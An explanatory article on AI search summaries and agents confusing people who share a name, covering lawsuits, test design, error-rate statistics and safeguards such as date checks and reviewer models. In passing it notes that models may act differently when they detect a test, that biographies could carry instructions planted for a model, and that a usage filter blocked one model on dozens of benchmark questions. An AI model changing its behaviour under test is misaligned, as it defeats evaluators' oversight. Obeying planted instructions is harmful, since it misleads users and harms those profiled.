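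American cases are at an early stage. In a ruling published in July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss conservative commentator Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false AI statements. The judge relied on ordinary defamation law and did not address the newer questions about AI. That ruling and Durkin's only let the claims continue. Defamation law also has no equivalent of the FCRA's dispute process, so a person who finds a merged answer depends on the company's goodwill to correct it until a court steps in.

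### When nobody reads the answer first

No agent acted on its own in these cases. People read the summary about MacIsaac, complained, and persuaded the First Nation to cancel, and the First Nation could later apologise because it knew what it had done and why. An agent that books musicians could read the same summary and send the cancellation without anyone checking it. The closest evidence of this kind of error comes from the simulated online shop, where agents sometimes changed the wrong customer's account.

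Cases of agents acting on the wrong person would be harder to find than bad search answers. Anyone can search for a musician and take a screenshot of the result, but only the sender, the recipient and whoever keeps the logs can see an agent's mistaken email or refund. The person affected may see only that a job application got no reply. A lack of published cases would therefore be a poor measure of how often this happens.

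### The cases that reach the news

There have been few lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy knew of only one American libel suit over AI output before Battle's in July 2023, and Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running collection of posts, later counted the eighth and ninth. Those totals include every kind of false statement, not only mix-ups between namesakes. If AI answers had merged one American adult in 10,000 with a namesake, about 26,000 people would have been affected, and a handful of lawsuits would be as consistent with that number as with a few dozen people affected.

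A person misidentified by an AI summary may never find out. MacIsaac's audience told him about the error, but a promoter who read the same summary and booked a different fiddler would have no reason to explain. A victim who does find out also needs a way to be heard. MacIsaac received offers of legal help from around the world after the first news stories, and he said he was suing partly to protect people without his public profile.

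A private person who denies a false AI answer may not be believed. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* quotes the complaint of a Utah man who says that an AI Overview falsely accused him of sex crimes. He alleges that strangers confronted him in shops, clients cancelled contracts, and many people dismissed his denials because of what Google had shown them. According to the complaint, the accusations appear nowhere else, so the software may have invented them, though it could still have confused him with someone of the same name.

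Lawsuits also overrepresent the most shocking errors. It may be worth suing over a summary that gives someone a namesake's murder conviction, but usually not over one that gives them a namesake's bankruptcy or poor exam results, even if they lose a job because of it.

The people in these cases also have unusual names, none nearly as common as Maria Garcia or James Smith, though people with very common names would seem most at risk of these errors because they share their names with the most people. Readers may be quicker to suspect a mix-up when they know that thousands of people share a name, and software may be less likely to write a confident summary about one of them. It is also possible that people with common names suffer the error more often but have a harder time proving that a summary was supposed to be about them.

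## How to test an agent for namesake errors

Lawsuits, audits and experiments don't show how many wrong matches an agent makes per person screened, broken down by how common the person's name is. Testers can measure this if they already know the truth about every applicant. They give the agent an applicant's file, a set of pages to search and an ordinary task, such as checking for a criminal record and emailing a report to the employer. Because the testers know whom each page is about, they can count the mistakes in the report and in what the agent did with it.

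### Choosing the cases

An agent that rejected every record would make no false matches, so the test needs cases with different right answers.

| Case | Right answer | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with one name and conflicting details | Leave the namesake's record out | False match |
| Relatives with one name at the same address | Leave the relative's record out | False match |
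| The applicant before a move, a new job or a change of name | Include the record | Missed match |
| Same name and too little else to compare | Escalate | Unsupported match |
| Some details missing, but enough left to decide | Decide | Over-escalation |

MatchDesk covers most of these, but it gives the model both records. A test of an agent that searches for records itself also needs many applicants with no pages of their own, because everything the agent finds under their names is about someone else.

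Each case should be tested with both common and rare names. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) isolates the effect of a shared name by comparing 1,400 research papers whose titles contain a shared short name with 1,400 whose short names are unique, matched by year, field and title length. A standard keyword search ranked the right paper first 85.1% of the time for unique names and 59.4% for shared ones.

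With synthetic people, testers can give the same life to a James Smith and to a James with a rare surname. The correct answers will differ, because a matching name and full date of birth nearly confirm the identity of the James with the rare surname, but not of James Smith, whose case the agent should escalate. The set of pages also needs a realistic number of namesakes, since a search among only two Maria Garcias would be far too easy.

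The test should also compare languages of origin, using common and rare names from each. Otherwise, a high error rate for Hispanic applicants could be due to either how common their names are or how the model processes them. Grouping all foreign names together could hide differences between languages. For example, Huyut's fuzzy search struggled with Turkish spellings of Arabic names but found 90.5% of the listed people whose Cyrillic names had a Turkish romanisation.

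Testers should take the names from census tables, not from a language model. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) tracks names that models keep inventing, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. A test full of them would cover few different names and might look like fiction to the agent.

*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a test on historical figures from the Mongol world, follows two rules worth copying. The researchers labelled the hard cases before they ran any model, so the results couldn't influence the labels. They also used 17 people for development and 67 others for the final test, so tuning on one spelling of a person's name couldn't help with another spelling in the final test.

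### Records, saved pages or the live web

One test is to give the agent two records and ask whether they describe the same person. This is easy to run and score, and it shows whether the agent can judge a match, but not whether its search results left out another person with the same name or whether an early mistake ended up in the profile it was building.

The live web is realistic, but a test on it is hard to repeat. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that pages change, which can make the recorded answers wrong, and that CAPTCHAs and other bot defences get in the way. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that seven recorded failures, 4.7% of those it audited, came from broken tasks rather than from the agent, mostly because of dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. A live search can also turn up the test's own answers, which *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*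 (2026) examines.

A saved set of pages with its own search tool avoids most of these problems. Every agent sees the same pages, and testers can repeat the test whenever the agent changes. But testers lose the real search engine's ranking, and they have to copy the real tool's limits. Zhao and colleagues' newest agents acted almost every time a search returned one record and no sign of another, so a search tool more helpful than the real one would make an agent look safer than it is.

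*Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC, 2021), the international standard for testing fingerprint and face recognition, classes tests on a fixed collection of samples as repeatable and tests in live operation as not repeatable. In live operation, a person's true identity may also be hard to establish.

Saved pages are therefore the best choice for measuring the error rate. Testers can give the agent the records directly to find out whether a failure came from searching or judging, and do a small live run to check whether the saved pages were realistic.

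### Synthetic people, volunteers and public figures

Synthetic people are the only ones available in large numbers for whom the correct match is known. Selvam and Ghosh's published set has 100,000 synthetic adults in 40,338 households, so a tester can pick out relatives who share an address or show the agent a person's record from before a move.

Using synthetic people reduces privacy problems but doesn't eliminate them. Selvam and Ghosh compared their synthetic people with well-known people on Wikidata, by name and birth year or birthplace, and got 342 flags. They couldn't check for resemblance to private people, since no suitable register exists and building one would itself threaten privacy. An invented arrest report about a Maria Garcia in Fresno must therefore stay inside the saved set, because on the open web it would be a false accusation against every real Maria Garcia there.

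Volunteers are the best judges of whether a page is about them, but checking results about real people is slow. Chen and colleagues had to check about 8,000 facts by hand for one tool, which limited their main experiment to 30 people. Volunteers can consent to a search for their own names, but the search may also return the arrest records of namesakes who have not consented. Testers can reduce the harm by recording only that a page was about someone else and then deleting the saved page.

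Public figures have biographies that are easy to check, and using their public record intrudes less than using a private person's. However, a model may know them from training, and a search for a famous name mostly finds the famous person. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports that earlier audits of how models name real people concentrated on Nobel laureates and other scholars. A private person who shares a celebrity's name would be a much harder case, and testers can invent that person.

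Synthetic people may be too clean to test an agent realistically. Real records have misspelt names, missing birth dates and newspaper stories that get someone's age wrong, while a generator adds only the mistakes its designers thought of. Selvam and Ghosh write that passing their consistency checks doesn't make their synthetic people realistic, and Huyut gives a similar warning about spelling errors generated by rules. If real data is messier than the test data, the test will probably underestimate how many errors the agent makes.

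Testers can partly check whether clean test data understates the agent's error rate by adding errors and missing details to the data in stages. If the error rate barely changes, the clean data did not understate it by much. If it rises steeply, they need to find out how messy real records are before they quote a rate. A live run with volunteers is a useful but weak check, because an agent with a true error rate of 5% could still make no errors among 60 people.

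Tests on tidy, invented records seem good enough for comparing two agents or finding failures, since an agent that confuses two tidy records will probably confuse two untidy ones. They are weaker evidence of how often an agent makes these errors in real use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that any such claim requires the test to resemble real use, and notes that models can behave differently when they detect a test. Pages about people who don't exist might let an agent detect the test.

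### Scoring the report and the action

Each type of mistake needs its own rate, with its own denominator:

- False matches, out of the cases where the evidence shows two different people
- Missed matches, out of the cases where the evidence shows one person
- Unsupported matches, out of the cases that the evidence can't settle
- Over-escalations, out of the cases that it can settle

Testers should report all four together, because an agent can bring any one of them to zero by doing badly on another. ISO/IEC requires biometric tests to report both false matches and missed matches, and advises against single summary scores unless they reflect how serious each error is.

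Testers should count blank, blocked and unreadable answers separately, because an agent that writes nothing makes no false matches. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test that counted an agent as successful when it returned nothing. Refusals can also distort the results. In DiscoBench, the test of clarifying questions in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, a usage filter blocked GPT-5.4 on 37 of 211 questions.

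Testers should also score the report and the action separately. One of Huyut's models often gave a correct reason and then made the wrong decision. An agent could also act correctly but get the report wrong, for example by emailing the right employer a report that contains a namesake's conviction. To score the action, testers should check the mailbox and the database after the run and not rely on the agent's account. To score the report, they can put a unique detail on each saved page, such as an unusual case number, and have software search the report for details from namesakes' pages.

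Software will miss a fact that the agent has reworded, so people need to read a sample as well. Two people checked the facts in Chen and colleagues' study. Both labelled about 30% of the samples, and they agreed on over 95% of those.

Asking which Maria Garcia the user wants counts as escalating. The test should give the agent the same instructions it will have at work, because an added warning about namesakes could make it look better. In DiscoBench, warning ten models that questions might be ambiguous raised their average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%.

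### How many cases are enough

To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a false match in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 independent cases with no false matches. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no false matches in n cases would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 2,995.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a quick rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After n operations without a complication, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3/n. By the same rule, a model with no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, one of the AI safety tests that Kaur discusses, could still have a failure rate of almost 0.6%.

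Three thousand cases is the minimum, and it is enough only if the agent makes no errors. If the agent makes one error, the testers need about 4,700 cases to make the same claim. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error.

Measuring an error rate takes many more cases than showing that it is low. According to ISO/IEC, a test needs at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. If the agent makes 1 error in 1,000 cases, that means 30,000 cases. Getting within 10% takes 260 errors, or 260,000 cases.

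The cases also have to be different people. Suppose testers run 300 people through the agent ten times each, and half of the variation in the results comes from differences between the people. The 3,000 runs then give only as much information as about 545 independent cases, or 3,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5). Some repeats are still useful, because a model can pass a case once and fail it the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of runs at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness in a model's answers. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a test's own questions and accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error.

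Small samples need an interval that can't fall below zero. In MatchDesk, grok-4.3 made one unsupported match in 160 cases, a rate of 0.6%. The usual textbook interval runs from −0.6% to 1.8%, which is impossible at the lower end. The Wilson interval, which Huyut used, avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula gives an interval of 0.1% to 3.5% for grok-4.3 and 4.3% to 12.7% for gpt-5.4, which made 12 unsupported matches. The pilot was therefore large enough to separate these two models, but far too small to show that either is safe.

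### From a test rate to wrongly matched people

If the test cases were a fair sample of applicants, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 wrongful matches among 100,000 applicants. A good test isn't a fair sample, because testers deliberately fill it with namesakes who have criminal records. To convert its results, they need to know how often real applicants are in that position:

Wrongful matches = applicants × share whose search turns up a namesake's record × share of those records the agent wrongly matches

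Testers don't need volunteers to measure how often a search for a name returns somebody's criminal record. They can draw names from census tables, search for them on the live web, count the searches that return a record and keep only that count.

The table works through 100,000 applicants with invented figures.

| Name | Applicants | Search turns up a namesake's record | Agent wrongly matches it | Wrongful matches |
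|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 5,000 | 60% | 5% | 150 |
| Fairly common | 25,000 | 10% | 2% | 50 |
| Rare | 70,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 3.5 |

The total is about 204 people, or 1 in 490, but almost no applicant's risk is close to that average. The risk is 1 in 33 for applicants with very common names and 1 in 20,000 for those with rare ones.

Uncertainty in the error rate also makes the number of wrongful matches uncertain. If the 5% came from 8 errors in 160 cases, the true rate could be between 2.6% and 9.6%, and the number of wrongful matches could be between 77 and 287 instead of 150. Each group of names therefore needs a large sample of its own. If 3,000 test cases had the same mix of names as these applicants, only 150 would involve very common names. Even if the agent made no errors on those, its true error rate for very common names could still be as high as 2%.

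### Finding faults in the test itself

Huyut found the 21 badly built customers by tracing the misses of a date rule that should have had none. Two such customers in the pilot had already raised the rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8%, but Huyut did not investigate. Testers should run a rule like this before they run the agent, and trace every miss.

On saved pages, the rule could compare full dates of birth wherever both the file and the page have one. Someone who didn't write the case generator should write the rule, because a rule that reuses the generator's code will repeat its mistakes. Selvam and Ghosh reapplied their four labelling rules to all 3,575 of their pairs and found no wrong labels. This shows that the labels follow the rules, but it can't show that the rules are right.

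Running deliberately bad agents is another easy way to check the scoring. An agent that matches everything should score 100% for false and unsupported matches and zero for missed matches. One that escalates everything should score 100% for over-escalation and zero for the other errors. Any other result means the scoring is broken.

Trained analysts should also work through a few hundred cases without seeing the answers. If they agree with each other but not with the answer key, the key may well be wrong. Their error rate should also be compared with the agent's, because an employer or bank considering an agent often already has people doing the job.

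## Safeguards and the evidence for each

A team whose agent does badly on such a test can add safeguards before the agent searches, while it gathers pages, when it decides whether a page is about the right person, and before and after it acts. Much of the evidence is indirect because researchers have tested few of these safeguards on people who share a name.

### Before searching

The mimeo tool checks whether a name is ambiguous before it collects anything. Kassis (2026) reports in *mimeo* that the check takes one web search and one model call, in a run that averages about 38 calls. If nobody is there to choose the right person, the tool stops and prints the setting the operator has to add. Kassis ran six studies of the tool but did not test this check, so its error rate is unknown.

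Kassis designed the check for well-known experts, and it would probably work less well for private people. A search for Maria Garcia might return an actress and a judge when the user wants a bookkeeper, so the list needs a "none of these" option. The check could also pass a name that several people share if only one of them has web pages. A census table would catch many of these cases, since it counts people whether or not they are online. For a very common name, the agent could skip the check and ask for a date of birth, an employer or a middle name.

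Details like these can be enough to tell two people with the same name apart. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) describes an agent that researched Christos P. Panagopoulos, Greece's ambassador to the United States from 2012 to 2016. A plain search for the name prominently returned a physicist. The agent distinguished the two by the diplomat's middle initial, birthplace, legal education and career, and its final set included no pages about the physicist. It needed 20 rounds of searching and kept 25 of 245 results. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, and an ambassador's career is far better documented than most people's.

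### While gathering pages

An agent that finds several possible people can keep a separate profile for each, so that it can file a page about a namesake in a different profile. The best evidence for this is the French company experiment by Han and colleagues, in which one wrong record in a profile roughly doubled the chance that some models would accept another. The agent can also compare each new page only with the details it started from, ignoring what it has added since. It then misses more true matches, because the models in the same experiment accepted far fewer true records when they had only one record to compare with.

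The agent also needs a rule for merging profiles. *AutoOntic* (2026), a system that turns text into a network of linked facts, lets two names merge only if every statement true of one is true of the other. When in doubt, the model should keep them separate. But one of its examples lets "Nolan [human]" merge with "Christopher Nolan [film director]". By the same logic, a "MacIsaac" in a court report could be merged into the profile of a fiddler with that surname.

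Every fact in a profile should carry its source and the identifier that links the source to the person. A label such as "linked by name and town only" shows readers that the match may be wrong, which a web link doesn't. The instructions for Kassis's tool require a source for every claim, but the software doesn't enforce this, and 4 of 22 published profiles contain a source label that points to nothing. The tool also checks quotations against the saved text, and it rejected 41 of 311 in eight test runs. Kassis notes that a quotation can pass this check even if the page is about somebody else. Software could also check the identifier label by confirming that the town or date of birth appears on the page.

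A person who can check only one thing at this stage should check the first few web pages the agent uses. Arvan and colleagues use a scholar's university page and Google Scholar, ORCID and LinkedIn profiles to identify the person a dossier describes. Checking these four links takes a minute or two, and the agent may then spend up to 25 turns building on them.

### Asking for more than a name

*When Names Cross Scripts* includes five pairs of historical people with identical names. All five models got every pair wrong when they saw only the names. When one of the models, Sol, also had historical evidence about each person, it got four pairs right and declined to answer the fifth.

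For an ordinary customer, the most useful extra identifier is usually a date of birth. Enigma's *OFAC Watchlist Screens*, a vendor's documentation for its own product, reports a false positive rate of 5% without dates of birth and 0.4% with them, with no loss of true matches. At those rates, a bank with a million customers would get about 50,000 false alerts without dates of birth and about 4,000 with them. In one of the documentation's examples, a "Joe Smith" whose list entry has no date of birth gets a match confidence of 1.0, so a user who reads only the score could not tell how weak the evidence was.

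The more common a name is, the more evidence a match should require. A matching date of birth is ample for a rare surname but far too little for James Smith. The experiments with language models don't test how much adjusting the requirement in this way helps.

When a record has no identifiers to compare, only the organisation that keeps the list can fix the problem. OFAC has started to do this. Willkie (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that in July OFAC removed 84 entries from its main list, some of them for people or organisations sanctioned over 20 years ago without enough identifying information to screen against. OFAC also improved the identifiers on 22 other entries.

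### Letting software compare the dates

Huyut proposes that ordinary software compare the dates of birth and the model judge only whether two names are variants of each other. The model could then clear an alert on the name alone only if it was confident and the customer's name wasn't close to another spelling of the listed one. Huyut did not test this, but the published causes of each model's mistakes allow a rough estimate of its effect. The table assumes that the models would judge names exactly as they did before.

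| Model | Listed people wrongly cleared, of 1,097 | If software compared the dates | If software also blocked decisions that contradicted the model's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 24 | 18 | 1 |
| gemma-4-31b | 17 | 11 | 11 |

The proposal would help two of the models a great deal but gemma-4-31b much less, because most of its mistakes were about names. The date rule also has to allow for small errors. Huyut tried a rule that escalated only exact date matches, and it missed 49.1% of listed people because about half of them had a small error in the date.

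Web pages often give an age instead of a date of birth, and software can convert that age into a range of possible birth dates. A story published on March 3, 2024 about a 41-year-old implies a birth date between March 4, 1982 and March 3, 1983, give or take a few days for a late report. This range rules out most namesakes, but many people with a common name will still fall within it.

### A second model that looks for doubts

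OpenSanctions uses two models to merge duplicate records in its own database, according to its article *How LLMs are changing screening*. A conventional name matcher first picks out the likely pairs. One model then acts as an analyst and decides whether to merge each pair, while another acts as a senior reviewer and is told to look for reasons not to trust that decision. If they disagree, a person decides. The instructions also give advice on each type of record, such as a warning not to merge the Real IRA with the Provisional IRA.

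In one case, the analyst model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician because the name, birth month and ethnicity agreed. The reviewer objected that he represented Ningxia in the national legislature in one record and Gansu in the other. In another case, two Austrian records had a similarity score of 0.97 but were for deputy councillors in two different villages, Schlins and Schruns.

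The same kind of reasoning can go wrong when someone changes jobs. OpenSanctions has seen models struggle with the idea that a defence minister can later become prime minister, because the jobs are so different. Different posts are evidence of different people only if one person couldn't have held one post after the other, so the models also need the dates of office.

OpenSanctions writes that its database now has fewer split records, but it gives no error rates. The method at least doubles the number of model calls, and it helps much less if both models make the same mistakes. If each model wrongly matched 4% of pairs of different people and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 0.16% of those pairs, but if they always failed on the same pairs, the rate would stay at 4%. Two models that read the same short news story, containing only a name and a town, will probably make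 the same mistake.

### Allowing an undecided answer

A model can't escalate unless its instructions allow it, and Smith and colleagues' instructions did not. When software rewrote their prompt to raise a small model's score, any pair without conflicts still counted as a match under the new version. This is unsurprising, because answering "can't tell" earned no credit.

Letting a model escalate as a third answer doesn't guarantee that it will do so well. All three MatchDesk models could escalate, but one often declared a match on thin evidence and another escalated most of the incomplete cases it could have settled. The system also needs a safe default for replies that software can't read. Huyut counted these as escalations, which can add many cases, since one model that Huyut dropped after the pilot gave readable answers to only 59% of its alerts.

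### The US Treasury's steps

OFAC recommends that organisations investigate a possible sanctions match in six steps:

1. Find out which list raised the alert. Many screening tools include lists from other agencies, such as the FBI's Most Wanted, and OFAC gives no advice on those.
2. Check whether the alert is about a listed name or about something else, such as a sanctioned country.
3. Compare the full list entry with everything known about the customer, and collect more information if necessary. Warning signs of a false match include a different date of birth, identity number, nationality or address, or agreement on only the first or last name. If the listed person is well known, photographs may settle it.
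4. If several details agree and nothing rules the customer out, follow the organisation's procedure for likely matches. For a valid match, check whether a licence or exemption allows the transaction.
5. Freeze the property or reject the transaction, depending on which sanctions apply.
6. Report what was frozen or rejected, and keep a record of the investigation.

An agent could do the first three steps and prepare the file for a person. The guidance doesn't specify how many details have to agree or mention how common the name is. The version it replaced in September 2026 was more mechanical. If only one of several names matched, there was no valid match, and a bank that lacked much of the customer's information had to get more. If there were several similarities, the bank phoned OFAC. The bank now makes the final decision itself, so its policy needs a rule for cases with little evidence.

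### Before acting

Before an agent sends a report or changes an account, it can show the user a detail that separates the recipient from anyone with the same name, such as the full email address or the employer. Confirming takes one click, but people who have to confirm every message will soon click without reading. The agent could ask only when someone else has the same name, which works only if its lookup tool returns both people. In the simulated shop that Zhao and colleagues used, returning both customers with the same name more than halved wrong-account changes. Nobody seems to have run a similar test for email.

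The best check before a refusal is to ask the person. An applicant knows her own middle name and where she has lived, so she can spot a namesake's record faster than any model. US law requires an employer who buys a background report to show it to her before refusing her, but generally doesn't require this of an employer whose own agent did the search. Any employer could still have the agent send her the finding and wait a few days for a reply. A dispute after the refusal is slower, and David Alan Smith lost about six weeks of work that way.

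Asking the applicant delays the decision and shows them a stranger's conviction. It also works only if someone has set up a way for them to reply. Kassis calls it an unresolved defect that people profiled by mimeo can't review, correct or remove what it wrote about them.

### After acting

OFAC wants a record of how an organisation investigated a possible match and what information it relied on, whatever it decided. An agent's log should also list everyone who received its report, because a correction has to reach all of them. A log doesn't prevent the first mistake, but it is needed to find other reports that repeat it.

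To stop the error from returning, banks keep lists of customers they have already cleared. OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance*, from 2015, calls this a common and legitimate practice. The screening software then typically stops raising the alert, which spares the customer repeated checks. But it can also hide a true match later, for example after OFAC adds a new person with a similar name. OFAC therefore advises banks to review the lists periodically, to allow new alerts when a similar sanctions entry changes, and to look again when a customer's address, date of birth or business changes. Recording that a particular customer is not a particular listed person is also safer than clearing the name, because clearing the name would let the listed person through as well.

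An agent can also store a lesson for itself, but that is less reliable than a fixed record. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) deletes or garbles such lessons to test whether agents follow them, and finds that they do not always do so. One of the lessons tells the agent to look up the exact name to avoid confusing similarly named people, which can't help when the names are identical. Another tells it to add roles or relationships to the search, which can help distinguish people with the same name.

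### Which decisions people should check

Huyut argues that human reviewers of sanctions alerts should check a sample of those the model cleared. Escalated alerts already go to a second investigator, but nobody looks again at cleared ones, and a wrongly cleared alert lets a sanctioned person through. In a background check, by contrast, a wrong match can lose an applicant the job, so a person should check every match before anyone acts on it, and also check a sample of the records the agent left out.

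Reviewing a random sample of cleared alerts will rarely turn up a mistake. Suppose a bank has 10,010 alerts, ten of which are true matches, and its model wrongly clears 1.5% of the true matches. On average it will miss 0.15 people, and a reviewer who reads 500 of the cleared alerts has less than a 1% chance of finding a miss. The bank would learn much more by adding invented customers to the queue, using the details of people on the sanctions list. If the model wrongly clears 2% of them, a test with 200 such customers has about a 98% chance of revealing at least one miss.

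A good explanation can also mislead reviewers. The analysis may be correct but attached to a wrong decision, as with qwen3.8-flash-next, or a working link may lead to a page about someone else with the same name. One remedy is to show reviewers the two records and reveal the model's answer only after they have written down their own. This takes longer, and people make mistakes too, as the Florida clerks did.

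### Human intervention and accuracy in EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), its new anti-money-laundering law, applies from July 10, 2027. Article 76(5) lets banks and other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties make decisions with automated processes or AI on three conditions:

- The system may use only data that the business obtained through its customer checks.
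- A decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to tighten or relax the checks needs "meaningful human intervention".
- The customer can get an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity.

Article 76 doesn't define "meaningful", but the European Union text gives the purpose, which is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary can't tell whether the record belongs to a namesake, so approving that summary seems unlikely to be enough. It is less certain that clearing an alert counts as one of these decisions. If it does, Huyut points out, a model that clears alerts by itself removes the human intervention that the law requires.

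Article 76 also requires data on criminal convictions and offences to be accurate, up to date and from reliable sources, and requires procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations and convictions. A namesake's conviction in a customer's file does not meet the accuracy requirement, even if the court record is reliable.

Employers and landlords are mostly outside this law, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers them. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to see the data about them and have errors corrected. These rights are of little use to an applicant who doesn't know that an agent has written about her.

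### More personal data and more missed matches

The main objection to these safeguards is that they need more personal data. A date of birth reveals an applicant's age to an employer, and an identity number is valuable to thieves. The safeguards also affect people who never applied for anything, because an agent that keeps a separate profile for each Maria Garcia collects data on all of them.

Collecting the data in stages reduces the problem. At Enigma's rates, a company that screened a million people by name and asked for a date of birth only after a possible match would need dates of birth from about 50,000 of them. A screening company can compare the dates itself and send the employer only the result. The agent needs to keep only the detail that ruled out each stranger with the same name, and can delete the rest.

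The law can prevent deletion. Under Article 77 of the EU regulation, a bank must keep its customer-check documents, unredacted, for five years after it ends the relationship or refuses the customer. It can store references instead of copies if it can produce the documents immediately. Someone the bank turned away because of a namesake may therefore stay in its records for five years, so the bank should record the correction next to the mistake.

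Some kinds of extra data are much more intrusive than a date of birth. OpenSanctions finds that models match people better when they can read biographies and other text, and the richest text about a customer is often in a bank's internal notes. A leak in 2023 showed that the private bank Coutts kept notes on the politician Nigel Farage containing phrases like "disingenuous grifter". OpenSanctions doubts that such material is fit for matching, and relies mainly on official public sources for its own data. Public text can also mislead, since people edit their own biographies and could insert instructions for a model.

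Stricter rules also miss more true matches if they discard every doubtful record. After the three big US credit bureaus tightened their rules on identifiers, they dropped all civil judgments, including the accurate ones. A rule that sends doubtful records for review loses far fewer, but somebody has to pay for the reviews. A bank screening against a sanctions list has good reason to pay, because missing one person can mean a heavy fine. An employer may not, and then it is usually fairer to leave the record out, because the applicant can lose the job over a false match, while the employer loses only some information if a conviction is missed. Leaving the record out is harder to defend for work with children, where a missed record could be dangerous. In that case, a fingerprint check is better than either omitting the doubtful record or reporting it.
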